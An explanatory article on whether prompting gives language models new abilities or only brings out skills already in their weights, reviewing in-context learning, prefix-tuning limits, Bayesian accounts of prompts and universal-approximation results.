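# Whether prompting can give a language model new abilities or only bring out those already in its weights

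## What it means for an ability to be latent in a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of writing, and most people then steer it with a prompt, which is text placed before or around a query. A well-chosen prompt can turn a bad answer into a good one. Researchers disagree about whether such a prompt gives the model a new ability or only brings out one that training had already put there.

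Many people who work with these models assume that prompting only brings out abilities already in the weights, and their vocabulary reflects this. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared the originality of several models' output under different prompts. Calling the model "the most creative person" helped some models much more than others, and the paper concludes that such prompts "reveal latent creative capacity" in models that can play a role. The scores show that originality rose in those models, but not whether the prompt revealed a capacity or supplied one. Calling the capacity "latent" assumes that it was already there.

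### How a frozen model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that determine what this arithmetic does to any input. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's predictions come close to the text that people wrote. GPT-3, the OpenAI model with which this dispute begins, has 175 billion weights. After training, the weights don't change, and the model is called "frozen" because the same input always yields the same probabilities for the next token.

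Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, set out the rest of the procedure. The network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. It stops when it draws a special stop token. If x is the query and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of an answer, the stop token included, the probability of that answer is

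P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The same weights produce every factor. A prompt changes only the context, which is the part to the right of the bar. The context contains all the tokens the model takes as input when it produces the next one, including its own earlier output. GPT-3's context could hold 2,048 tokens, and those of later models can hold far more.

Developers fine-tune a trained model by training it further on examples of the task they care about. This changes the weights, so the model computes different probabilities from the same text. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and it affects the model's output only while it is in the context.

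Suppose a prompt ranks the ten digits in an invented order, 7, 2, 9, 4, 0, 5, 1, 8, 3, 6, and asks for the numbers 3, 9, 5, 7 sorted accordingly. The right answer is 7, 9, 5, 3. Ten digits can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the training text is unlikely to have included any examples of sorting by this one. A good model sorts the numbers easily when the prompt gives the order, but without the prompt a model could get the answer only by luck. Was the ability to sort by this order already in the weights?

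### Where the assumption comes from

Before GPT-3, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, asked whether a large enough model could do tasks without fine-tuning. They kept GPT-3's weights fixed and gave it the task in the context, as an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one solved example (one-shot), or an instruction with as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Examples usually helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. They called this in-context learning, a term that now covers any improvement on a task that comes from material in the context while the weights stay fixed.

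In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms, including "in-context learning", are "agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks when people use it or only recognises patterns from its training. Later in the paper they place these possibilities on a spectrum, and suspect that GPT-3's position on it varies by task. They thought that translation must come from training, while unscrambling words and using made-up ones seemed more like skills the model picks up on the spot.

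Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples in a prompt mostly do "task location": they point the model to a task among the many it has already learned. In translation from French, for instance, a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach the vocabulary and grammar, so the model must already have these, and the examples can only make clear that the user wants a translation. If that is right, a prompt that makes this clear without examples should work as well. They tested one that gave only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, with the French sentence filled in. The BLEU scores below, which measure overlap with human translations, are for two smaller versions of GPT-3.

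| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' format, no examples (rerun) | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Brown and colleagues' format, 10 examples (rerun) | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon format, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon format, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| 64 examples, as Brown and colleagues reported | 36.4 | 38.3 |

On Curie, the larger of the two models, the bare colon prompt beat ten examples in the original format, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by a tenth of a point. Adding a single example made the results worse, apparently because the model treated it as part of a continuing story. This is good evidence that examples sometimes only show the model which task to do, but much weaker evidence that they never do more. No prompt in the experiment reached the scores that Brown and colleagues had reported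 with 64 examples, a condition that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun, and everyone already agreed that a model must learn translation in training. Reynolds and McDonell themselves wrote only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its examples.

They also proposed a sharper test, but left the analysis to others. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it had often continued in French or printed blanks instead of attempting a translation. If examples only help the model locate the task, the scores with no examples and with 64 should be close once these non-attempts are excluded.

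Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning, the terms researchers now use. In task recognition, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it could already do, then does it using what it learned in training. In task learning, it works out from the prompt a rule or mapping it did not already have. A request to sort numbers from smallest to largest needs only recognition. A request to sort them in an invented order seems to need some learning, since that order exists only in the prompt. The two may also use partly separate mechanisms inside the network, as *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports.

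### Two senses of "latent"

People who call an ability latent in a model's weights may mean either of two things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between the two meanings.

In the broad sense, an ability is latent if some prompt, however long or hard to find, makes the model show it. More exactly, there is a prompt p such that, for nearly all queries x in the task, the probability of a correct answer given p and x exceeds some threshold δ. The threshold is needed because a model assigns at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens, so any answer could turn up by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, discuss a slightly more general version, which also lets the tester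 vary settings such as the sampling method. They call it the "orthodox analysis" and suspect that most machine-learning practitioners hold it.

The common assumption that a prompt can bring out only what is latent in the weights is true by definition in the broad sense of "latent", which requires only that some prompt makes the model show the ability. If a prompt gets a model to do something nobody had seen it do, the ability was latent because such a prompt exists. Failure doesn't count against the assumption either, since a different prompt might work. Arram Sabeti wrote in the essay *GPT-3* (2020) that a failed attempt by GPT-3 "only proves that your prompt didn't work". That is sound advice for anyone testing a model, but an assumption that no experiment could disprove doesn't help explain how prompts work.

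The broad sense also makes the number of latent abilities oddly large. A model that can sort digits by any order a user states has 3,628,800 latent sorting abilities, one for each ordering of the ten digits. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that prompts can make a specially constructed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) emulate any computable function. In the broad sense, every program anyone could write is latent in that network, just as it is in a new laptop with nothing installed.

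The broad sense is still useful because a given model may not have every ability latent in it. Yu and colleagues prove that no model with fixed weights can solve every task with prompts of reasonable length, meaning at most polynomial in the length of the answers. But the fact that an ability is latent in this sense is not evidence that the prompt contributed nothing.

In the narrow sense, an ability is latent if training already built the specific skill and the prompt only selects it. This claim can be false, and it seems false for the invented order, since training is unlikely to have built a skill of sorting by 7, 2, 9 and so on. A defender could reply that training built the general skill of sorting by a stated order, and the prompt only supplied the order. Whether the ability was latent then depends largely on how finely one divides skills, because a coarse enough division makes nearly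 every success a case of selection, while a fine one makes every new order, format or vocabulary something learned.

Evidence can help a little with this choice. If a model has one general sorting procedure that takes the order as an input, it should have little extra trouble with unfamiliar orders. Older models had a good deal of trouble. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 correctly put thirteen words in alphabetical order but made mistakes putting the same words in reverse order. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the invented order. Models had to sort words by an altered alphabet, with r and p swapped, for example, and the task also included a second exercise, finding errors in sorting. GPT-4o scored 22.0%, while DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored 68.0% and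 77.5%. All of these models are now old, and the scores combine both exercises, so they don't show how much difficulty the new alphabet caused by itself. Still, the results make it risky to infer that a model has a general sorting skill because it can sort by a familiar order. The general skill may also come in degrees.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model that returns 3, 5, 7, 9 when given the invented order may be unable to use that order, or it may be able to use it but default to the usual one. The first would be a failure of capability, or what the model is able to do, and the second a failure of disposition, or what it tends to do or value. Elicitation is the effort to overcome failures of disposition so that the model performs as well as it can.

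Harding and Sharadin build this distinction into their account. They object that the orthodox analysis counts coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be right, but no one would take it as evidence that the model can add. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By "tries", they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task.

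One proposed behavioural test checks whether the output changes when an evaluator alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. For example, a prompt might ask for 23 + 34 and also tell the model to answer 57. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is obeying the instruction will still answer 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not change the answer. The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures how often the rest are correct.

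The account makes good sense of some familiar techniques. Solved examples in a prompt, on Harding and Sharadin's reading, get the model to try the intended task and not some other. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning raise its chance of success once it tries. Further training on human ratings of a model's answers mostly lowers how often it tries to do harmful things, and leaves it able to do them. (A hard case remains. If such training worked so well that a model would never try, whatever the prompt, most people would say the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.)

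The account does not settle the case in which the prompt itself carries information. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt among the background conditions of a test, like the lighting in a room where somebody is sorting genuine Ming vases from forgeries. But a prompt, unlike lighting, may contain instructions for the task. Suppose the tester explains the invented order in a fixed introduction before every list of numbers. A good model's answers will be right, and they will change when the numbers change but not when the request is reworded. By this account, the model then has the ability to sort by 7, 2, 9 and so on, and by the same reasoning it has the ability to sort by each of the other orders. The account excludes a prompt that supplies the answer but allows one that supplies the method. That is reasonable if the question is what the model can do, but it leaves open how much of the skill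 came from training and how much from the prompt.

### Three views

On the selection view, training builds every specific skill a model will ever show, and the examples and instructions in a prompt only select among those skills.

On the supply view, a prompt can give a model a new ability by providing a rule, fact or procedure that is missing from its weights. Training built a general capacity to use such material, but that is not the same as building each skill the material makes possible.

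One view is that selecting a skill and learning one differ in degree, and that most prompts do some of both. How much each contributes depends on the task, the model and the amount of material in the context, and has to be measured in each case.

The views differ on five questions. Can reading a text give a model knowledge that its training did not? Can a model improve by trial and error over a long context while its weights stay fixed? If testers try many prompts and find no dangerous capability, how much can they conclude? When examples in a prompt shift the values a model expresses, have they changed its values or brought out a character it learned in training? Can a developer who tests a model before release bound the risk from an agent that will run for weeks and keep adding to its context and notes?

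## The case that prompts only select skills the model already has

Two arguments support the view that prompts only select skills the model already has. The first is that the transformer's architecture limits how far text placed before a query can change the way the model processes that query. The second is that the training objective rewards a model for using a prompt as evidence about which familiar task it has been given. Both arguments rest on proofs, so their strength depends a good deal on what the proofs assume.

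### What a prefix changes inside one layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked what adding text before a query can change in a transformer with fixed weights. They analysed prefix-tuning, which is more powerful than a text prompt. A text prompt, or hard prompt, consists of ordinary tokens, each with its own fixed vector, or list of numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that need not match any token. A program tunes these vectors gradually, as training tunes weights, until the model does well on the task. Prefix-tuning places tuned vectors before the input at every layer instead of only the first. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that performance dropped a lot when the program tuned only the vectors at the first layer, and it ranked hard prompts lower still.

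A prefix can reproduce the effect of any hard prompt inside the network by copying the vectors that the prompt's tokens would have produced at each layer. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to prompts placed before the query, including solved examples.

The limit comes from attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the text. (The rest of the layer, a small network called an MLP, processes each position separately.) A layer usually contains several attention heads, which work side by side. Let xᵢ be the vector at position i. To update it, a head scores every position j for its relevance to i:

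zᵢⱼ = c (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ).

Here Q and K are matrices of weights and c is a constant. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵢᵣ),

and outputs an average of the vectors in those proportions, after multiplying each by a third matrix of weights, V:

tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vxⱼ.

Now put a prefix vector p in front, at position 0. The scores among the other positions stay as they were, because each depends only on its own two vectors and the weights. All that changes is the sum at the bottom of the fraction, which gains the term exp(zᵢ₀). The prefix takes a share Aᵢ₀ and leaves 1 − Aᵢ₀ for everything else, so the new share of each position j is

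A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − Aᵢ₀).

Putting these shares into the formula for the output gives

t′ᵢ = Aᵢ₀ Vp + (1 − Aᵢ₀) tᵢ.

Suppose an attention head gives three digits in its input, 0, 3 and 6, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The 0 still gets twice as much as the 3 and six times as much as the 6. Another prefix could take more or less, but none could give the 6 the largest share of the three. Now suppose the first number in the head's output was 10 without the prefix, and the first number in Vp is 2. With the prefix, the output's first number becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The prefix moves the output toward Vp, which is the same for every input, and the input affects only how far the output moves.

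Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit because it can change Q and K, which can change the order of the shares. Petrov and colleagues tested both formulas on an attention head in the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and the predicted values matched the actual ones.

In theory, a longer prefix can do more, because each of its vectors shifts the attention layer's output in its own direction and the input can affect how attention divides among them. But in a prefix of ten vectors tuned for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this division hardly varied with the input in the first layer, so the ten vectors acted much like one. The division varied more in a few later layers.

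### Experiments on very small networks

If a prefix can only pull a layer's output in a fixed direction, it is surprising that prompts work as well as they do. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the pull selects among skills the model already learned in training. They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks each network had seen.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi trained a network with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits, each from 0 to 7, into ascending order. It got 91% of sequences entirely right, attending to the smallest digits first. They then tried to make it sort in descending order, once by fine-tuning all the weights and once by tuning only a prefix, a single vector placed before the input. Fine-tuning reversed the attention pattern, but the prefix did not change it.

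Another one-layer network, with four heads, learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, and the network did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector was enough to make it do any chosen task almost every time. The network seems to have computed all four answers in different parts of its internal vectors, and the prefix biased the next stage toward one of them. Without a prefix, the output of the attention step had no visible relation to the task the network then did, but with prefixes the outputs fell into four clusters, one for each task.

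To test new tasks, they trained a 40-layer network on the same four tasks, then tuned prefixes of twelve vectors for the new ones. One new task combined two old ones, sorting in ascending order and then adding 1. The other, "double histogram", replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. None of the training tasks involves counting. To rule out the explanation that a prefix has too few parameters to tune, they also trained a four-layer network and compared a prefix with LoRA, using the same number of tunable parameters for both. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to the weight matrices.

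A last test concerned memory instead of procedure. A four-layer network learned to translate 4,921 English words into German and then had to switch to Spanish. The prefix and the LoRA update each had about 67,000 trainable parameters.

| What the network learned first | New task | Prefix-tuning | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up (1 layer) | Sort down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
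| Four tasks (1 layer) | One of the four | 90–98% | High for all four (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | Sort up, then add 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | Double histogram | 1% | Not reported |
| Four tasks (4 layers) | Double histogram | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |
| English to German (4 layers) | English to Spanish | 0.18% | 94.8% (LoRA) |

The 0.18% amounts to about ten words, such as "solar", that are the same in English and Spanish.

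The pattern fits the selection view well. Prefixes picked out trained skills and joined two of them, but did not produce a skill that training had left out. The results are not equally strong evidence, though. In the one-layer sorting network, the derivation practically guarantees that the prefix will fail. It gives no such guarantee for the 40-layer network, where the 1% means only that the tuning program did not find a good prefix, and such a program can miss prefixes that exist. In one further run, a 32-layer network with prefixes of 50 vectors failed at adding 1 and at sorting in either direction, all of which it had learned in training. Although this was a single run, it makes failure an unreliable sign that a skill is missing. The comparison with LoRA is better evidence because it shows that the same number of tuned parameters can teach the task when they go into the weights. Together,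 the results support the claim that prefixes are a poor way to teach a network to count, but not the stronger claim that they can't teach it.

Another result also fits the view badly. The task was to replace every digit that occurs fewer than N times with a zero, where N is the first digit of the input. This needs counting too, yet networks with 16 and 32 layers reached about 50% with prefixes of 100 vectors. Petrov and colleagues call this surprising and say that combining trained skills may not fully explain when prefixes work. The result may be less surprising than it looks, because a network could get many cases right without counting. When N is 0 or 1 the right answer is the input itself, and when N is large it is nearly always a row of zeros.

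### Why the limit weakens in deeper networks

The claim that a prefix can't reorder attention holds strictly for one layer, given the same input to that layer. But the prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write m for the fixed vector Vp from the first layer, αᵢ for the share of attention the prefix took from position i there, and s(a, b) for the second layer's score of vector b by vector a. With the prefix in place, position i scores position j at

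(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) s(tᵢ, tⱼ) + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) s(m, tⱼ) + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) s(tᵢ, m) + αᵢαⱼ s(m, m).

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second depends on the prefix and on what is at position j, so it can raise one position above another. Suppose the digits 0 and 6 again have old scores of 2 and 1, and every α is 0.5. If s(m, t) is 0 for the digit 0 and 3 for the digit 6, the first two terms add up to 0.5 for the 0 and 1 for the 6. The last two terms are the same for both, so the 6 now gets more attention. A prefix can therefore cause a reordering in the second layer that no prefix could cause in the first, and large language models have dozens of layers.

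Prefixes are still limited, because each of the added terms depends on the content of at most one position, whereas fine-tuning can also change how the contents of two positions combine. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes are probably still much less expressive than fine-tuning, but they leave the formal analysis open. They also note that the result may not cover a prompt placed after the text it concerns, because the prompt's vectors then depend on that text. This gap matters because people often paste in a document and put the instruction below it.

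*When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* (2024) reflects these doubts in its wording, which differs between versions. In the abstract in the University of Oxford's repository, prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the April 2024 version, they "may not be able to". People who cite the paper as proof that prompting can't add abilities are relying on the stronger wording. The same researchers later showed that, for some specially chosen weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any sequence-to-sequence function.

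Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked for the limit in real language models and did not find it. They tuned prefixes for LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, removed the prefix's own share from the attention in the last layer, and found that the remaining pattern differed considerably from the original. They showed only two inputs, but a second measurement is consistent with this result. On a scale where 1 means that a network's internal vectors keep the same structure, Qwen scored 0.82 against the original with a prefix of 32 vectors and 0.998 with a LoRA update, so the prefix disturbed the network far more than the weight change did.

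Prefixes still did worse than LoRA on the tasks themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off that follows from the same formula, t′ᵢ = Aᵢ₀Vp + (1 − Aᵢ₀)tᵢ. The attention shares of the prefix and the input must add up to 1, so a prefix with a large share leaves little for the input, and one with a small share has little effect. To avoid this, they built a variant in which the prefix doesn't compete with the input for attention, and it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29 percentage points on average. But the variant also adds a trainable matrix that makes it more flexible in general, so its better results don't prove that the trade-off was the cause.

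If they are right, the selection view loses some of this support, because a prompt would be weak from having to share attention with the query, not from being able to call up only trained skills. Other proofs also limit how much a prompt can do, but they don't show where the skill comes from. Yu and colleagues prove that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens. They also show that when the prompt is far longer than the answer, a prompt that gets the model to give some answer to one query will get it to give nearly the same answer to any other query of equal length that ends in the same token. For some transformers, a prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's avoids both problems. The theorem about long prompts shows that every transformer has a point where the second problem begins, but it doesn't locate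 that point. A model that can answer different questions about the same book-length prompt has evidently not reached it.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) show in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make any transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Past a certain number of pairs, the share of possible answer sets that a prompt can produce shrinks exponentially, however long the prompt. The first results of this kind, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), concerned tasks that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't memorise from a prompt. These limits are compatible with the view that prompts can supply new abilities, which requires only that a prompt can add something.

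### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), by Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives a similar limit from the training objective. The argument doesn't depend on how attention works, so it applies to any kind of network that training has brought close to the best possible predictor.

They describe training as a loop. Each round draws a task at random, and the network has to predict a sequence that the task generates, without being told which task it is. Over many rounds, the best it can do is to predict

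P(next | x) = Σ P(next | x, τ) P(τ | x),

where x is the text so far and the sum runs over all the training tasks τ. This is an average of what an expert on each task would predict, and the averaging uses the probability of each task given the text. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

P(τ | x) ∝ P(x | τ) P(τ).

The prior, P(τ), is how often task τ came up in training, and P(x | τ) is how likely that task is to produce the text x. On this account, a prompt is evidence that raises the probability of tasks likely to produce such text and lowers that of the others, which shifts the model's behaviour. A task that never came up in training has a prior of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so no prompt can raise that task's probability.

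Language models don't train on labelled tasks, but Genewein and colleagues argue that ordinary text has much the same structure, because it comes from many different sources and a reader has to infer which one produced it. Xie and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple text generators would learn from examples in its context by inferring which generator produced them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns that this result depends on assumptions about the generators and is not a theorem about natural-language prompts in general.

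The newer paper states when a perfect prompt exists, meaning one after which the model predicts as well as if it had known the task all along. Such a prompt always exists if the target is a single task with a prior above zero, because a long enough string of ordinary tokens will concentrate nearly all the probability on that task. There may be no such prompt if the target is a mixture of several tasks, even when each of them appeared in training, or if it includes a "substantially" novel task, one that requires behaviour unlike that of any expert in the average.

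### Prompting a predictor of coin flips

Coin flips give a simple example of the argument. Suppose each training sequence comes from a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(n + 2).

The first target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the prompt is a string of flips. After 2 heads and 8 tails, the predictor gives heads a probability of 3/12, or 0.25. After 20 heads and 80 tails it gives 21/102, about 0.206, and longer prefixes can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.2. A good prompt must also keep the prediction near 0.2 as new flips arrive, which is another reason length matters. Three tails in a row give exactly 1/5, but a single head after them moves the prediction to 2/6. After 100 flips, a single head moves it by less than 0.01.

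The second target is a mixture. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and flips it throughout. An ideal predictor for this game starts at 0.5, moves quickly toward whichever coin the flips suggest, and never goes beyond 0.2 or 0.8. No prefix makes the trained predictor behave like that, as a run of heads shows:

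| Probability of another head after a run of | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor for the two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Trained predictor, no prefix | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Trained predictor after a prefix of 5 heads and 5 tails | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

A balanced prefix doesn't produce an even mixture of two coins, because it shifts the predictor's probability toward coins that are roughly fair. No prefix can produce the mixture if the predictor starts from an even spread over all coins, since any string of flips produces a single peak of probability and the mixture needs two. Other kinds of training allow exceptions. For example, if training had used only two coins, with chances of heads of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prefix would leave both equally probable.

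Genewein and colleagues confirmed this in a small transformer and in an LSTM, an older type of network. For the single coin, they tried every possible prefix of six flips, and even the best fell short of the ideal. A soft prompt of six tuned vectors reached it. No prefix, hard or soft, reached the ideal for the two-coin mixture, even when the soft prompt was extended to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning did so in both networks, as did LoRA in the transformer. The networks had trained for every coin in the mixture, so these failures came from the way evidence adds up, not from a missing skill.

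A further result counts against the selection view. The researchers also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer, keeping its random initial weights frozen. On the two-coin game it came close to the ideal predictor, although its performance fell off quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning. The network had no trained skills for a prompt to select, so most or all of its ability must have come from the tuned vectors combined with whatever structure random weights happen to have. This result covers only soft prompts, and hard prompts are much more limited.

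### Whether language models fit the Bayesian picture

The argument applies to a language model only to the extent that the model is close to the ideal predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates the error that comes from uncertainty even an ideal predictor would have, which shrinks as the context grows, from the error that comes from the gap between the ideal predictor and the actual model. Despite the word "provably" in the title, the size of that gap in a given language model has to be measured. Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as models improve, but list several things that could prevent this, including limited data and inputs unlike anything in training.

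Recent measurements are mixed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests how language models update their beliefs as evidence comes in. In one test, a model must work out which class a protein belongs to from a series of experiments. The classes and experiments have invented names and random probabilities, so the model can't have learned the answer in training, and the correct probabilities are known at each step. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Models that could reason before answering computed the correct probabilities exactly in the easier version, and with tools for running code they came close even where no exact formula exists.

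These results don't bear directly on the selection view. The tests mostly concern hypotheses stated in the prompt, while the Bayesian argument concerns a weighing of tasks that happens inside the network and may never appear in its output, so a model might do one badly and the other well. The paper also cites more relevant earlier work, in which models weighted evidence differently depending on its position in the context. An ideal predictor of coin flips would use only the number of heads and tails, not their order. Language models are therefore at best roughly Bayesian, and a proof about ideal predictors does not strictly apply to them.

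### What counts as a new task

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a new task. In the coin experiments, it's clear which tasks are new because the researchers chose the training tasks. Genewein and colleagues grant that it may be hard to say what is "substantially novel" for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Nobody has a list of the tasks implicit in its training text, and such models can carry out sophisticated algorithms.

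Even in the coin example, "selection" has a broad meaning. Training with random coins will almost certainly never include one that lands heads exactly 20% of the time. Genewein and colleagues do not count that coin as novel, since it belongs to the family the network trained on. But the network identifies the coin by estimating its chance of heads from the flips, which most people would call learning from data. Similarly, if the model has a general skill of sorting by a stated order, a prompt that gives the invented order of digits "selects" an order that the model has never seen. The Bayesian argument supports selection in this broad sense, but not the narrower claim that training built each specific skill.

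The family can be much larger. Genewein and colleagues consider Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical ideal that averages over every process a computer could run. They show that for any computable target, including the two-coin mixture, some prompt brings the predictor's predictions as close to the target as desired. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether short ones would work is an open problem. For this predictor, the claim that prompts only select is true of every computable task, so it rules nothing out, much like the broad sense of "latent". The Bayesian argument is therefore strong for a network trained only on coins, but it weakens as training covers a wider range of tasks, as has happened with language models.

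In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) examine unfamiliar instructions separately from unfamiliar tasks. For example, speakers of Indian English may write "please revert with the numbers" when they want a reply, while a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. Suppose that training never paired the word with the task of replying. If the prompt uses the word consistently and adds N solved examples, the word misleads the model by a fixed amount, while the evidence from the examples grows with N. The error then falls at least as fast as βe^(−αN), with α and β positive constants, apart from any error due to the model's distance from the ideal. If each example comes with a different unfamiliar label, the misleading effects can also add up, and the outcome depends on whether they or the evidence grow faster. The proof has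 to assume how the model treats wording it never saw with the task, because the training data alone don't determine this. Under that assumption, the result supports the selection view, because a model's success with a strangely worded prompt doesn't show that it has learned a new task.

Tong and colleagues accept that a prompt can't select an unfamiliar task, one with a prior of zero, but they point out that a model may still be able to carry it out as a chain of steps, each of which is a task it knows. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) similarly concludes that examples lead the model to tasks it saw in training, tasks similar to those, or combinations of them. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of twenty steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, the chain succeeds about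 41% of the time.

This extends the selection view to much of what people ask of language models, including tasks that nobody has done before. However, Tong and colleagues analyse how a model carries out a given plan, but not how anyone arrives at it. When a user writes the plan into the prompt, every step may be a skill from training, but the user has chosen and ordered the steps.

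## The case that prompts can supply abilities the model lacked

A user who writes a plan into a prompt, choosing the steps and their order, is doing much the same thing as a programmer. A processor can carry out only a small set of simple instructions, yet it does new things whenever someone loads a new program, and few people would say it could already do them. The supply view treats the prompt as a program and the language model as the processor that runs it. This requires a network whose behavior varies greatly with the prompt while its weights stay fixed, and several proofs show how much it can vary.

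### A prefix that works as a lookup table

Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed that, within one layer, a prefix can't change how input positions divide attention among themselves. But those positions also attend to the prefix, whose contents the prompter chooses. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), they used this control to make a single attention head with fixed weights approximate any continuous function.

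The prefix works as a table of the function's values. Each of its vectors has one part for an address aₖ, which is a possible input, and another part for f(aₖ), the value of the function at that input. The fixed weights compare the query x with every address and return

h(x) = Σₖ exp(λ x · aₖ) f(aₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ x · aₖ).

This is an average of the stored values that gives the most weight to those whose addresses are closest to x. The constant λ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The queries and addresses all lie on a sphere because a dot product measures closeness only among vectors of equal length.

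Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, and the prefix stores the values 10 at 0°, 20 at 90°, 30 at 180° and 20 at 270°. With λ = 5, a query at 30° gives 86% of the weight to the first value and nearly all the rest to the second, so the output is about 11.4. Adding more addresses puts stored values closer to the query, and increasing λ reduces the influence of distant ones. With enough addresses and a large enough λ, the output can be as close to f(x) as desired. Changing the values in the prefix produces a different function without changing the model's weights.

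The circle only illustrates the theorem, which covers inputs of nine or more numbers and functions whose slope stays within a fixed limit. The theorem allows the prefix to be enormous. For inputs of nine numbers, the bound on its length grows as 1/ε³⁷⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. With ordinary training, one would expect the number of parameters to grow only as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error would multiply it by 256. Petrov and colleagues note that a better proof might show that a shorter prefix is enough.

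Their construction needs T + 2 attention layers for a sequence of T vectors. Two layers compress the whole sequence into a single number, and each of the others computes one output. They think it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce this arrangement. They find it more plausible that a prompt changes how a model processes single tokens, while attention patterns learned in training move information between tokens. If so, a prompt could teach a model a new task as long as the task needed no new attention pattern.

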